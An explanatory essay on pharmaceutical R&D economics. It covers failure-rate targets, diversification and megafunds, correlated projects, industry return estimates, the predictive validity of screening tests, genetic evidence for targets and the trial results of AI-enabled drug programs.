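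A company can also fail fast while aiming for few failures in late trials. In the example with 100 drugs, the stricter standard cut the Phase III failure rate from 65% to 45% but raised the overall failure rate from 92% to 94%. It also reduced the company's net value by $400 million, which neither rate measures. A manager who tracked only Phase III would report a great improvement, and one who tracked the overall rate would report slightly worse results.

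Setting the failure rate as a target is risky because managers can lower the rate without developing any more drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a comparison of more than 3,000 projects at biotechnology and established companies, stresses that companies choose which compounds enter trials, partly for commercial reasons. Managers judged by the failure rate can choose compounds that resemble proven drugs. They can also put off stopping a weak project, since a drug still in trials doesn't yet count as a failure.

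### The pull of familiar drugs

Research by Krieger and colleagues on novel drug candidates suggests what a low-failure target would encourage. They score chemical similarity from 0 to 1. Mevacor, the first approved statin (a type of cholesterol drug), scored 0.25 against its closest predecessor. Zocor, which the FDA approved four years later, scored 0.82 against Mevacor.

In their data, 18% of candidates won approval, while a candidate one standard deviation more novel had about a 13.6% chance. A manager who wanted a low failure rate would choose the familiar candidate, even though the novel one was the better investment.

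Novel drugs' extra failures seem to happen mostly before Phase III. Among drugs that had reached Phase I or Phase II, greater novelty lowered the chance of approval by about five percentage points. Krieger and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among those that had reached Phase III. Companies therefore learn about many of the extra failures before they pay for the most expensive trials. Novel drugs also didn't consistently need more trials or patients. This helps explain how they can fail more often and still be better investments.

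Chemical structure is an imperfect guide to what a drug does. Crestor and Lipitor, for example, have different structures, but doctors often prescribe either one for the same patients. On average, though, structural novelty reflects new biology. A candidate one standard deviation more novel was over 40% more likely to be the first aimed at its target.

Krieger and colleagues suggest that the fear of having to ask for more money after a failure could also affect decisions inside a company, where a division manager may choose safer projects to avoid explaining a failure to the chief executive or the board. They didn't test this directly, but a low-failure target would give such a manager another reason to avoid risk.

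To separate the effect of extra money from the effect of new demand, their study of the Medicare drug insurance compared companies that sold the same share of their drugs to older people and had similar patent protection overall. For example, two companies might each sell one drug used mostly by older people and one used less by them. If one company has a long patent on the first drug and the other has a long patent on the second, the company whose drug for older people is protected longer can expect more money from the insurance.

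Companies whose expected gain was one standard deviation larger started 11% more new candidates. Most of the extra novel candidates were in early development, and near copies did not clearly increase. These companies also started about 7% more candidates for diseases that were new to them. So companies with more money to fall back on took more risks, mainly at the stage where they could still stop cheaply.

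### Companies that carry on too long

Small companies with one or two drugs have the opposite problem. If their only drug fails, the managers may lose their jobs or have to start again. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, set out the incentive in a simple model. A company should start a Phase II trial if:

p × X − I ≥ A

Here p is the chance of success, X is the value of succeeding, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. Managers may also benefit personally from continuing, for example by keeping their jobs. If they add this benefit to the left side, they will go ahead with some trials that aren't worth their cost.

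To test the idea, Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. They classed companies with no more than $30 million in annual revenue as early-stage, then divided these into companies with less than $30 million in cash and companies with more.

| | Established companies | Small companies with less cash | Small companies with more cash |
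|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Together, the small companies moved 61.4% of their drugs into Phase II, but only 13.6% of those went on to Phase III. In their Phase II trials, tumors shrank in about 6% of patients on average, compared with 12% at established companies. If the small companies had simply had worse drugs and judged them by the same standards as established companies, they should have stopped more of them after Phase I, but they stopped fewer.

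The small companies with more cash would have done better with more failures in Phase I. Three-quarters of their drugs advanced to Phase II, so they would have looked best by Phase I results alone. But they ran 31 Phase II programs for each drug that reached Phase III, while established companies ran about three. At an illustrative cost of $60 million per Phase II trial, that is $1,860 million for each drug reaching Phase III, compared with about $170 million for established companies.

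Guedj and Scharfstein found little evidence that small companies continued because they were pursuing more valuable drugs. Their drugs were about as novel as those of established companies, and allowing for novelty and market size hardly changed the results. The drugs that small companies launched also sold less, averaging $108 million in the third year compared with $204 million for established companies. That comparison covers only 7 launches by small companies and 17 by established ones, and established companies may be better at selling drugs.

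Inexperience could also explain poor results, but it doesn't easily explain why small companies with more cash did worse than those with less. Optimism might explain that difference. Managers who sincerely overrate their drug will behave much like managers protecting their jobs, and the two can't be distinguished in the study. The results for companies with more cash are also based on few drugs. If four more of those drugs had reached Phase III, the share that did so would have risen from 3% to 16%.

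Extra money seems to have had different effects in the two studies. In Krieger and colleagues' study, it led companies to start more novel projects, and those projects were more valuable. In Guedj and Scharfstein's study, companies with more money spent more on weak projects. A likely reason for the difference is that the companies in the first study already had at least one approved drug and could choose among several new candidates, while many of the small cancer companies in the second had nothing else to work on.

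Raleigh thinks companies make their worst decisions when they are short of both money and alternatives. The cancer data support the part about alternatives but not the part about money. To make stopping easier, she recommends that companies decide before each experiment which results would justify continuing, and that they treat a quick, well-founded decision to stop as an achievement.

Her example is Nimbus Therapeutics, which shut down 70% of its programs between 2016 and 2022 for scientific and commercial reasons. It moved the staff and money to its other programs, including one that targets the protein TYK2. The drug company Takeda now owns that program. Stopping was probably easier at Nimbus because its staff had other projects to move to.

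## Spreading risk across many projects

Nimbus could close most of its programs because it had others to fall back on. Holding many projects also makes a company's results more predictable, which is known as diversification. If a company has n projects, each has a probability p of success, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each candidate has a 9% chance of approval, a company with 10 candidates has a 61% chance of at least one approval. The chance rises to 91% with 25 candidates and 99% with 50.

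The number of approvals also varies less in relation to its average. The standard deviation divided by the average is:

√((1 − p) / (np))

Because n is under the square root, a company has to quadruple its projects to halve this relative variation. With 25 candidates, the standard deviation is 64% of the average, and with 100 it is 32%. A company with 100 candidates can expect an average of 9 approvals and will usually get between 6 and 12.

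Diversification doesn't change the average result per project, so it can't make projects that lose money on average profitable. In the earlier example, where trials cost $80 million and successful drugs were worth $2,000 million, a candidate with a 3% chance of success lost $20 million on average. A company with 1,000 such candidates would lose $20,000 million on average and have only about a 3% chance of making any profit.

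### A fund for 150 drugs

In 2012, the finance researchers Jose-Maria Fernandez, Roger Stein and Andrew Lo proposed using diversification to attract new investors to drug development. They started with a simplified project that costs $200 million and has a 5% chance of success. A successful drug takes ten years to develop and then earns $2 billion a year for another ten. Discounted at 10% a year, those profits are worth $12.3 billion at launch. The expected annual return is:

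(0.05 × $12.3 billion / $0.2 billion)^(1/10) − 1 = 11.9%

This is a good return, but an investor in one project has a 95% chance of losing everything. A fund could invest $30 billion in 150 such projects. Its expected return would still be 11.9%, but if the projects were independent, it would have a 99.95% chance of at least one success.

One success would return only $12.3 billion of the fund's $30 billion. The fund would need three successes to get its money back and seven to earn 10% a year. It would have about a 2% chance of getting fewer than three and a 37% chance of getting fewer than seven.

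Fernandez, Stein and Lo put the standard deviation of the annual return at 423% for one project and about 35% for 150, which is 423% divided by √150. The 423% is the standard deviation of the total ten-year return, about 1,340%, divided by √10. It is hard to interpret because a single project's annual return can only be −100% or +51%. The standard deviation of the number of successes, as a percentage of the expected number, is easier to understand and falls by the same proportion, from 436% to 36%.

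Steadier results would let the fund borrow. It could promise bondholders $24.6 billion after ten years, the value of two successes, with only a 0.4% chance of failing to pay in full. At an interest rate of 3.85%, investors would lend $16.8 billion, and shareholders would supply the other $13.2 billion. Fernandez, Stein and Lo gave the shareholders' expected return as 21.5% a year, but that figure omits repaying the bondholders. With repayment, it is about 18%. That is still more than the 11.9% expected without borrowing, because the fund borrows at a low rate, but shareholders also take more risk.

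The three researchers called this kind of fund a megafund. They also ran a more realistic simulation based on past cancer drugs. According to the summary in *The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a fund of $5–15 billion would have paid shareholders 8.9–11.4% a year and bondholders 5–8%.

### What became of the proposal

Kumar, Lo and colleagues (2024) write in *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation* that most people in the industry thought the sum was unrealistic. Even the largest venture capital funds in biotechnology were much smaller. In 2015, Kumar and Lo helped found BridgeBio Pharma, which develops drugs for genetic diseases, on the same principle. Many of these diseases each result from a single faulty gene, so researchers have a clearer idea of what a drug needs to do, and one project's failure has little bearing on whether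 another fails. Kumar and colleagues, who all helped found or run BridgeBio, say that the approach may not suit fields with too few projects or projects that are too closely linked.

Diversification across unrelated diseases didn't guarantee success for another company, Centessa. A venture capital firm created it by combining ten businesses with one drug each, in fields ranging from hemophilia to narcolepsy, and it sold shares to the public in 2021. The blog Owl Posting considers Centessa a closer match to Lo's idea than BridgeBio and says that the model did not work. (One company is little evidence either way.)

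Lo and his co-authors acknowledge in the 2026 paper that nobody has yet launched a pure megafund. They think this may be because investors lack standard ways to measure the risk of drug projects. A company affiliated with the research team now sells such measures. They propose a $12.5 billion fund that would cover eight disease areas, invest at every stage of development and buy royalties on approved drugs. In their simulations, the fund pays shareholders an average of 12.0% a year before management fees.

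Much of that return comes from borrowing. Without debt, the same fund earns 8.4% a year, slightly less than the 9.045% that Cho and colleagues use as the drug industry's average cost of capital, the return that investors in the industry require. The fund's investors might accept less because a diversified fund is less risky than most drug companies. But the fund also depends on buying projects cheaply from owners who demand high returns. With the lower discount rates of 2021, project prices in the simulation rise and the shareholders' return falls from 12.0% to 8.6%.

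### Projects that fail together

Suppose all 150 projects in the 2012 example rest on one theory of a disease. The theory has a 10% chance of being right, and if it is right, each project has a 50% chance of success. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, and the fund would still average 7.5 successes. But it has a 90% chance of getting none, compared with 0.05% if the projects were independent. If the fund instead backed 50 unrelated theories of this kind with three projects each, it would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

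Statisticians measure such links with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 for independent projects and 1 for projects that always succeed or fail together. If every pair of projects has the same correlation, the relative variation in the number of successes is:

√(((1 − p) / p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n))

Adding projects shrinks only the part of the formula divided by n. Once n is large, almost all the remaining variation comes from ρ, and adding more projects barely reduces it. The table shows the relative variation when each project has a 5% chance of success.

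| Number of projects | Independent | Correlation of 0.05 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 436% | 436% | 436% |
| 10 | 138% | 166% | 231% |
| 50 | 62% | 114% | 203% |
| 150 | 36% | 103% | 198% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 97% | 195% |

Nobody knows the true correlations well. Lo and Siah, in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, found no historical estimates and assumed a correlation of 0.20 at each phase for a set of rare-disease drugs. That figure applies to single phases, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. Drugs for the same disease may be much more strongly correlated. For *A Portfolio Approach to Accelerate Therapeutic Innovation in Ovarian Cancer* (2019), specialists judged how closely 25 projects were linked, and the researchers assigned each pair a correlation of 10%, 25%, 75% or 90%.

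Alzheimer's disease shows the risk of concentrating an industry's research on one idea. Schneider-Joseph's *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* describes the leading academic theory, that a buildup of the protein fragment amyloid-β causes the disease. Companies aimed much of their research at amyloid, with disappointing results for many years. Developing ten amyloid drugs gives much less protection against failure than developing ten drugs with different targets, because a flaw in the theory would affect every amyloid drug.

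In 2014, Lo and other researchers proposed spreading the risk by running 64 Alzheimer's projects in parallel. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reported that the plan would require more than $38 billion, mostly from public funds. According to Medical Xpress (2014), the researchers' model predicted a double-digit long-run return on the public's investment.

Some amyloid drugs eventually succeeded. The FDA approved Leqembi in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, and both modestly slow patients' decline. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation called them breakthroughs in *Advancing Treatments Through Our Signature Focus On Diverse Targets* (2023), though it still funds research on many other targets. The earlier failures were therefore correlated, but not perfectly, and a better drug for the same target could still work.

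In *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion found evidence that this happens across the industry. They compared each drug that had entered trials with other drugs aimed at the same target. When the approval rate of those other drugs was one percentage point higher, the drug's own chance of approval was 0.94 points higher. This relationship remained after accounting for differences between disease areas. Success can spread in the same way. After the first cancer drugs that block PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that restrain the immune system, showed that the approach worked, the number of approved antibodies of this type rose to at least nine.

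Conter and Ion also drew random portfolios from past drug projects and combined them with simulated trial costs. About 79% of single-drug portfolios had no approvals, compared with fewer than 1% of 20-drug portfolios. About 21% of the drugs that entered Phase I in their data won approval, partly because approval in any one of the United States, Japan or the European Union counted. Random selection rarely puts many drugs with the same target into one portfolio, so the outcomes were almost independent. When the researchers instead picked targets at random and included every drug for each one, the portfolios had a worse balance of return and risk in every starting year from 1998 to 2013. They consider this closer to how companies choose, since expertise in one target is hard to transfer to another.

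Their single-drug portfolios averaged 0.57 approvals per billion dollars, while their 20-drug portfolios averaged 1.05. This difference comes from averaging ratios, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and doesn't show that diversification raises average returns. Suppose one drug fails after costing $50 million and another wins approval after costing $350 million. As separate portfolios, they produce 0 and 2.9 approvals per billion dollars, an average of 1.4. As one portfolio, they produce one approval for $400 million, or 2.5 per billion, even though the drugs and the spending are the same.

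### A few drugs earn most of the money

The examples so far have given every approved drug the same value, but some drugs sell hundreds of times more than others. The blog post *Pharmaceutical portfolio strategy implications of base rate probability of launch* simulated the effect of this variation, based on 2019 sales. It cites published studies in which the best-selling tenth of drugs accounted for more than half of all sales. In its own model, the top tenth account for about 60%. The average drug earns $4.56 billion over its lifetime, but half of all drugs earn less than about $1.48 billion.

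If a drug entering Phase I has a 7% chance of reaching the market, it is worth 0.07 × $4,560 million, or about $319 million, on average. The post simulated companies that paid exactly this much for each drug:

| Phase I drugs in the portfolio | Portfolios that lost money |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 59% |

At that price, the average profit across all portfolios should be zero. Most portfolios still lost money, because the few that held a drug with very large sales made enough to offset the losses of the rest. The simulation leaves out the years of waiting for sales and the cost of making and selling the drugs, so real results would be worse at the same price.

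According to the post, a company expecting 20 launches should be willing to pay about twice as much for another drug as a company expecting two. That makes sense if each company wants at least an even chance of a profit, but if they care only about the average profit, the drug is worth the same to both.

Forecasts for drugs still in development are similarly uneven. *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, a 2026 report by the consulting firm Deloitte, covers 20 large drug companies and counts each use of a drug separately. About 9% of the uses in late development account for around 70% of forecast sales, after adjusting for the risk of failure. More than half of the uses are expected to bring in less than $250 million in their best year. One very successful drug can therefore matter more to a company than dozens of failures, as Humira did for AbbVie.

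### More "shots on goal"

In the early 2000s, many companies tried to make up for failures by starting more projects, a strategy known as "shots on goal". *Trends in clinical success rates and therapeutic focus* (Dowden and Munro, 2019) reports that companies later became more selective. The roughly 30 companies in its data had far fewer early projects by the end of the decade, partly because of mergers. Between 2010–2012 and 2015–2017, the chance that a drug entering Phase III would reach the market rose from 49% to 62%. For a drug entering Phase I, it rose only from 6% to 7%.

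If fewer drugs failed late but the overall failure rate barely changed, more must have failed early. The figures imply that the share of drugs passing Phase I fell from roughly 55% to 47%. Companies probably saved money this way, but they didn't become much better at choosing drugs to test in people.

This doesn't prove that "shots on goal" was a bad strategy, because we can't tell from the data what would have happened if companies had kept starting as many projects. The value of extra projects depends on their quality and on how much they differ from existing ones. Adding more drugs for a target a company already works on does little to reduce the company's risk. Conter and Ion found that among drugs starting Phase I, the number per target nearly doubled, from 1.04 in 1998 to 1.99 in 2023. The number of targets also grew, though, so companies that want to diversify have more to choose from.

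### Who carries the risk

Large companies can best absorb failures because they have many candidates and income from approved drugs. Yet the 20 largest companies sponsored 11% of trials in 2023, down from 28% in 2003, according to Conter and Ion. Over the same period, the share sponsored by other drug companies rose from 13% to 31%.

A small company with one candidate will probably fail, but its shareholders can spread their risk by owning shares in many companies like it. The company still has to raise new money for each trial, and investors may be unwilling to provide it when markets are weak. In the United States, lack of funding was the stated reason for 2.2% of terminated trials in 2000 and 7.8% in 2023. Conter and Ion found that these terminations were more common when share prices were volatile and investors were pessimistic.

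Some of these trials probably lost their funding because the drug looked weak. But a fall in the stock market has nothing to do with whether a particular drug works, so some promising drugs were probably abandoned too. Still, in the worldwide data, only 1,268 trials ended for lack of funding, compared with over 8,300 that ended because of business decisions, which were more common at the largest companies.

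Employees can't spread their careers across many drugs the way shareholders can spread their savings. A scientist who works on six drugs over 30 years, each with a 9% chance of approval, has a 57% chance of never seeing one approved. She may resist closing a weak project if her job depends on its survival, as may the managers of a small company with one drug. Fernandez, Stein and Lo expected a large fund to reduce this problem because its managers could move money from failing projects to better ones. That would reassure employees only if they could move to the better projects too.

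Patients can't spread their risk across diseases either. A fund with successful drugs for asthma and psoriasis may have done well for its investors, but a person with Alzheimer's disease needs several different attempts at treating that disease.

### Whether the whole portfolio pays

Since 2010, Deloitte has estimated the return that the largest drug companies can expect from their research, with the cost of failures included. It calculates the internal rate of return, the annual return at which forecast income from drugs in late development would just repay what the companies spent. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* and the 2026 report give these averages:

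| Year | Projected annual return |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% |
| 2014 | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 4.3% |
| 2024 | 5.9% |
| 2025 | 7.0% |

The average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, consistent with Eroom's law, the long rise in research costs per drug. These companies' latest return on research, 7.0%, is still below the 9.045% cost of capital that Cho and colleagues use. If both figures are right, investors can expect to earn less than they require for the risk, even though the companies are large and diversified.

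Most of the recent recovery comes from drugs that act on the gut hormones GLP-1 and GIP, mainly for obesity and diabetes. Without them, the 2025 return would be 2.9%. This comparison is slightly unfair, because a few drugs have always earned most of the industry's profit, and removing the best sellers would make any year look poor. But these drugs work in similar ways and compete for many of the same patients, so an unexpected side effect or a fall in prices could hurt many of them at once. In a press release, Deloitte warned of a "bubble" effect. The median company's return, which depends less on a few exceptional drugs, was only 4.0%.

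The returns are also forecasts based on analysts' predictions of 20 or more years of sales, as *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022* explains, and many of the drugs have yet to win approval. Drugs leave the calculation once regulators approve them, and the exit of valuable COVID-19 products helps explain why returns collapsed in 2022. The group of companies has grown from 12 to 20, and past figures have changed. *The status quo of the development of decentralized clinical trials* cites a Deloitte estimate of 1.8% for 2019, while the later series gives 1.5%.

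The cost per drug is also easy to misread. Deloitte calculates it from the companies' research spending and the number of drugs in late development, which fell by 4.6% in 2025. A company that becomes stricter in its early trials will have fewer drugs in late development, so its cost per drug can rise at first even if its research is improving.

Other evidence points to higher returns, at least for successful drugs. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* suggests that cancer drugs have earned so much that companies may have put too much of their research into cancer. But the study compares costs with sales income rather than profit, and the researchers acknowledge it may have missed drugs that sold poorly.

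Deloitte's figures also cover only the largest companies, which obtained 61% of their late-stage drugs from outside in 2025. When a large company pays a high price for a small company's drug, its return falls and the small company's investors gain. The return on all drug research could therefore be higher than 7.0%. It could also be lower, because the calculation leaves out the small companies whose drugs failed before anyone bought them.

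## How well candidates are chosen before trials

Holding more candidates makes a company's results steadier but doesn't improve the candidates themselves. Critics of the industry have a stronger case when they argue that many failed drugs should never have entered trials and better tests beforehand would have kept them out.

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows how much the tests matter. Suppose a company has 10,000 candidates, and 100 of them (1%) would work in patients. Its test passes 80 of those 100. It also wrongly passes 10% of the 9,900 that wouldn't work, or 990. The company therefore takes 1,070 candidates into trials, and 80 succeed:

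80 / (80 + 990) = 7.5%

The failure rate is 92.5%, even though the test classifies about 90% of the candidates correctly. Bad candidates are so much more common than good ones that the small share the test wrongly passes makes up most of the candidates in trials.

Now suppose that a better test wrongly passes only 2% of the bad candidates, or 198:

80 / (80 + 198) = 28.8%

Patients get the same 80 drugs, but the company runs 792 fewer trials. At $80 million per attempt, as in the earlier examples, it saves about $63 billion. Suppose the company instead used a test that passed all 100 good candidates but still passed 10% of the bad ones. It would gain 20 drugs, but its failure rate would fall only to 90.8%.

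### Better tests or more candidates

Most laboratory tests give a score rather than a pass or fail. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modeled how companies use these scores. In their model, each candidate has a true usefulness in patients, which nobody can observe before trials. Only candidates that score above a cutoff on a test advance. A company that screens more candidates can set a higher cutoff because it needs only a few to pass.

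How well a company chooses candidates before trials depends on its test's predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their true usefulness. A test with a predictive validity of 1 ranks candidates exactly as their results in patients would, while a test with a validity of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

Scannell and Bosley assume that candidates' test scores and usefulness are both normally distributed. If a test has predictive validity ρ, a candidate that scores s standard deviations above average is expected to be ρ × s standard deviations above average in usefulness. Its true usefulness varies around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

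In a 2022 follow-up, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues give an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to succeed, meaning at least 3.1 standard deviations above average in usefulness. If a company advances only the top-scoring one in 10,000, the candidates that pass score about 4.0 standard deviations above average. With a predictive validity of 0.4, their expected usefulness is 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.6, and about 5% are good enough to succeed. Raising the predictive validity to 0.5 increases their expected usefulness to 2.0 and the share that are good enough to about 10%.

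To get the same improvement with the old test, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates. Candidates in the top one in 400,000 score about 4.8 on average, which gives an expected usefulness of 1.9. Screening more candidates raises the best scores only slowly, and when the test is weak, expected usefulness rises by only a fraction of that increase.

Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in predictive validity mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened, and sometimes could offset a hundredfold change. Screening more candidates helped a lot only when the test was already good. They often got similar results with other distributions.

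Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In a version of the model where a tenth of candidates are good, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds if it uses one test with a predictive validity of 0.9, but 70 if it uses three tests in a row with a validity of 0.6 each. An extra test can even make the choice worse if it mostly repeats an earlier test and is only weakly related to results in patients.

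Scannell and colleagues also estimated what better tests would be worth to a typical large company, treating all its work before Phase I as a single test. They estimated that raising that test's predictive validity from 0.5 to 0.6 would be worth nearly as much as doubling the profit from every approved drug.

These results come from a model. Researchers can rarely measure predictive validity well, because companies never learn how the candidates they rejected would have done in patients. Confidently distinguishing a test with a predictive validity of 0.5 from one with 0.7 would take hundreds of candidates with known results. Scannell also has a financial interest, since he sells advice to companies that market such tests. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the main uncertainty is how much real tests could improve.

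### Good and bad tests in practice

The history of antibiotics fits the model well. In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes on infected mice and discovered Prontosil, which doctors used against streptococcal infections. About 70 years later, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins. It found no broad-spectrum drug (one that works against many kinds of bacteria) worth testing in patients. In the model, the best of 200 candidates on a test with a predictive validity of 0.8 has roughly a 10% chance of working, compared with about 2% for the best of 10 million on a test with a predictive validity of 0.2.

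Scannell and colleagues think the modern screens failed largely because a compound that blocks an isolated protein may be unable to enter a living bacterium or stay inside it. Domagk's tests in mice would have revealed that problem immediately. The screening method was not the only change, since GlaxoSmithKline also wanted broad-spectrum drugs, which are harder to find, and its collection of compounds was poorly suited to bacteria. However, companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with methods much like Domagk's.

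Stroke research offers a clearer case of avoidable failure. Scannell and colleagues cite a 2007 review of 97 drugs that had shown some benefit in animals and then been tested in stroke patients. Only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug tPA clearly worked. Researchers gave tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, to animals a median of 10 minutes after the stroke began, but to patients a median of 5 hours after. Anyone planning the trials could have noticed this difference without any new science.

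A new test can also let researchers work on a disease they couldn't work on before. Scientists isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no good way to screen drugs against it. About a decade later, researchers created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves reliably inside cells. Companies used replicons to develop drugs that now cure most patients quickly. Replicons were less realistic than the whole virus, but they reproduced the part of its biology that the drugs had to stop.

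Cancer researchers long tested drugs on fast-growing cells, and the drugs they found worked best in fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukemias. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Scannell and colleagues argue that tests on fast-growing cells were useful for the few cancers that resembled them, but that companies wrongly relied on them for the rest.

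Poor tests can stay in use for decades. Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests lead to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics and leave little reason to develop more drugs for the same diseases. Companies then move to diseases that still have only poor tests, which may be one cause of Eroom's law. Companies also don't always examine their tests closely. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 documents that companies wrote for doctors running Phase I trials. Fewer than a third gave any reason for choosing the animal tests used to assess the drug's benefit, and none compared those tests with the alternatives.

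### The same failure rate with better or worse drugs

A test can be uninformative without changing the failure rate. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, distinguish between the result a company observes in a trial, the drug's true effect on whatever the trial measures, and the drug's real ability to succeed as a product. For example, a trial might precisely measure a drug's effect on a blood marker that has little to do with whether patients get better.

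In the main example, a candidate starts with about a 5% chance of being good enough to earn more than other investments would. The table compares tests that have a predictive validity of 0.5 to 0.8 with tests that have none.

| Stage | Share of candidates passing | Chance that a survivor is good enough, informative tests | Chance that a survivor is good enough, useless tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trials | 69% | 6% | 5% |
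| Phase I | 54% | 11% | 5% |
| Phase II | 34% | 24% | 5% |
| Phase III and review | 61% | 38% | 5% |

In both versions, about 89% of the candidates that enter Phase I fail. But 38% of the approved drugs are good enough in one version, compared with 5% in the other.

Mellnik and Scannell chose the numbers to give pass rates close to typical ones, so the percentages are illustrative. They also set the pass rate at each stage separately, whereas in reality, if better drugs reached Phase III, more of them should pass. The example therefore shows that two industries with the same failure rate can produce very different drugs, but not that better tests would leave the failure rate unchanged.

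It also exposes a weakness in the usual way of valuing a drug in development, which multiplies pass rates by costs and rewards, as in the earlier example of a company that stops after a failed trial. Two companies with the same costs and pass rates get the same valuation, even if one is much better at telling good drugs from bad.

### AstraZeneca's "5R" reforms

Companies have solved at least one selection problem. Around 1991, about 40% of failures occurred because the body absorbed the drug badly or cleared it too quickly, according to research cited in Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*. Companies then began checking for this early in the laboratory, and by 2000 the share was about 10%, but the overall failure rate didn't fall by a similar amount.

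AstraZeneca tried to fix several problems at once with a framework known as the five Rs: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and set out the framework. BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) reports that the share of candidates completing Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Both figures count from when the company picks a candidate for development, before Phase I, so they aren't directly comparable with the likelihoods of approval given earlier.

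The evidence for the almost fivefold improvement is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) notes that the company's own staff wrote the report and that it covers one research unit. A single unit takes few drugs through Phase III in five years, so a few results could change the rate considerably. The 4% also came from an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely even without reforms.

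AstraZeneca introduced the framework in 2011. The typical durations that Deep Phenotype cites add up to about seven and a half years from choosing a candidate to finishing Phase III. Few candidates chosen under the new rules could have finished Phase III by 2016, so most of the late-stage successes probably came from drugs the company had chosen before the framework. The reforms may still have helped it decide which of those drugs to continue and which patients to test them in.

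BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that unfamiliar biology would be a harder test. Filipova and colleagues add that AstraZeneca changed how it validated targets, selected patients, assessed safety and used laboratory models, so nobody can credit the improvement to any one change. The figures make it plausible that careful selection helps a good deal, but they don't measure how much.

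### Targets with genetic support

Human genetics provides better evidence because researchers can compare thousands of drug programs across many companies. If people born with a less active version of a gene are less likely to get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may help prevent or treat that disease. This genetic variation is a natural experiment in people, so it provides evidence that tests in cells or animals cannot.

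Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched drug programs added to the Pharmaprojects database since 2000 with databases of genes linked to diseases. They counted each pairing of a target with an indication once, even if companies had tried several drugs for it. Of 29,476 pairs, 2,166 had genetic support. Among the 13,022 pairs in the main comparison that had reached Phase I, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to lead to an approved drug.

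The advantage was 3.7-fold when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, where researchers can be more certain which gene is responsible. In most disease areas, it was largest in Phases II and III and smallest in Phase I. One would expect this pattern if genetics helps companies choose targets that matter to the disease, since Phase I mainly tests safety.

Scientists discovered most of these genetic links after the drug programs had started, so companies can't have produced the result by putting more effort into programs they knew had genetic support. But *Human genetics as a model for target validation* points out that a successful drug might lead scientists to study the genetics of its target. This is less of a problem for studies that scan the whole genome without choosing genes in advance, and an earlier analysis using only those studies found a 1.8-fold advantage.

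King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later approvals and found that it did for single-gene diseases. But according to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, it is unclear how much companies would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets from the start.

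Even if the whole advantage of genetic support is real, the failure rate would remain high. Suppose programs without genetic support succeed 10% of the time and programs with it succeed 26% of the time. About 7% of the pairs that have reached Phase I have support, so the overall success rate is about 11%. If companies raised that share to half, the success rate would be 18%. That would be about 60% more successes from the same number of programs, but 82% would still fail.

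Minikel and colleagues estimate that drugs have reached human trials for only 1.1% of the genetically supported pairings of a gene and a disease. That leaves companies plenty to try, though many of the remaining pairings may be unusable because chemists don't know how to make a drug that acts on the protein the gene encodes.

### AI-enabled programs

Some companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to design molecules, find targets or decide which patients to treat. In the IQVIA Institute's 2026 comparison of small companies, 75% of AI-enabled programs passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for other programs at companies of similar size. Roland reports that the two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and that too few programs had gone through Phase III to compare.

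A high Phase I rate means little by itself, as the small cancer companies with more cash showed in Guedj and Scharfstein's study. The Phase II result is therefore more important. If AI had only helped weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. If 75% of programs passed Phase I and the later pass rates stayed at Chancellor's industry averages, the likelihood of approval would be:

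0.75 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 10.6%

That compares with 6.7% for the industry as a whole.

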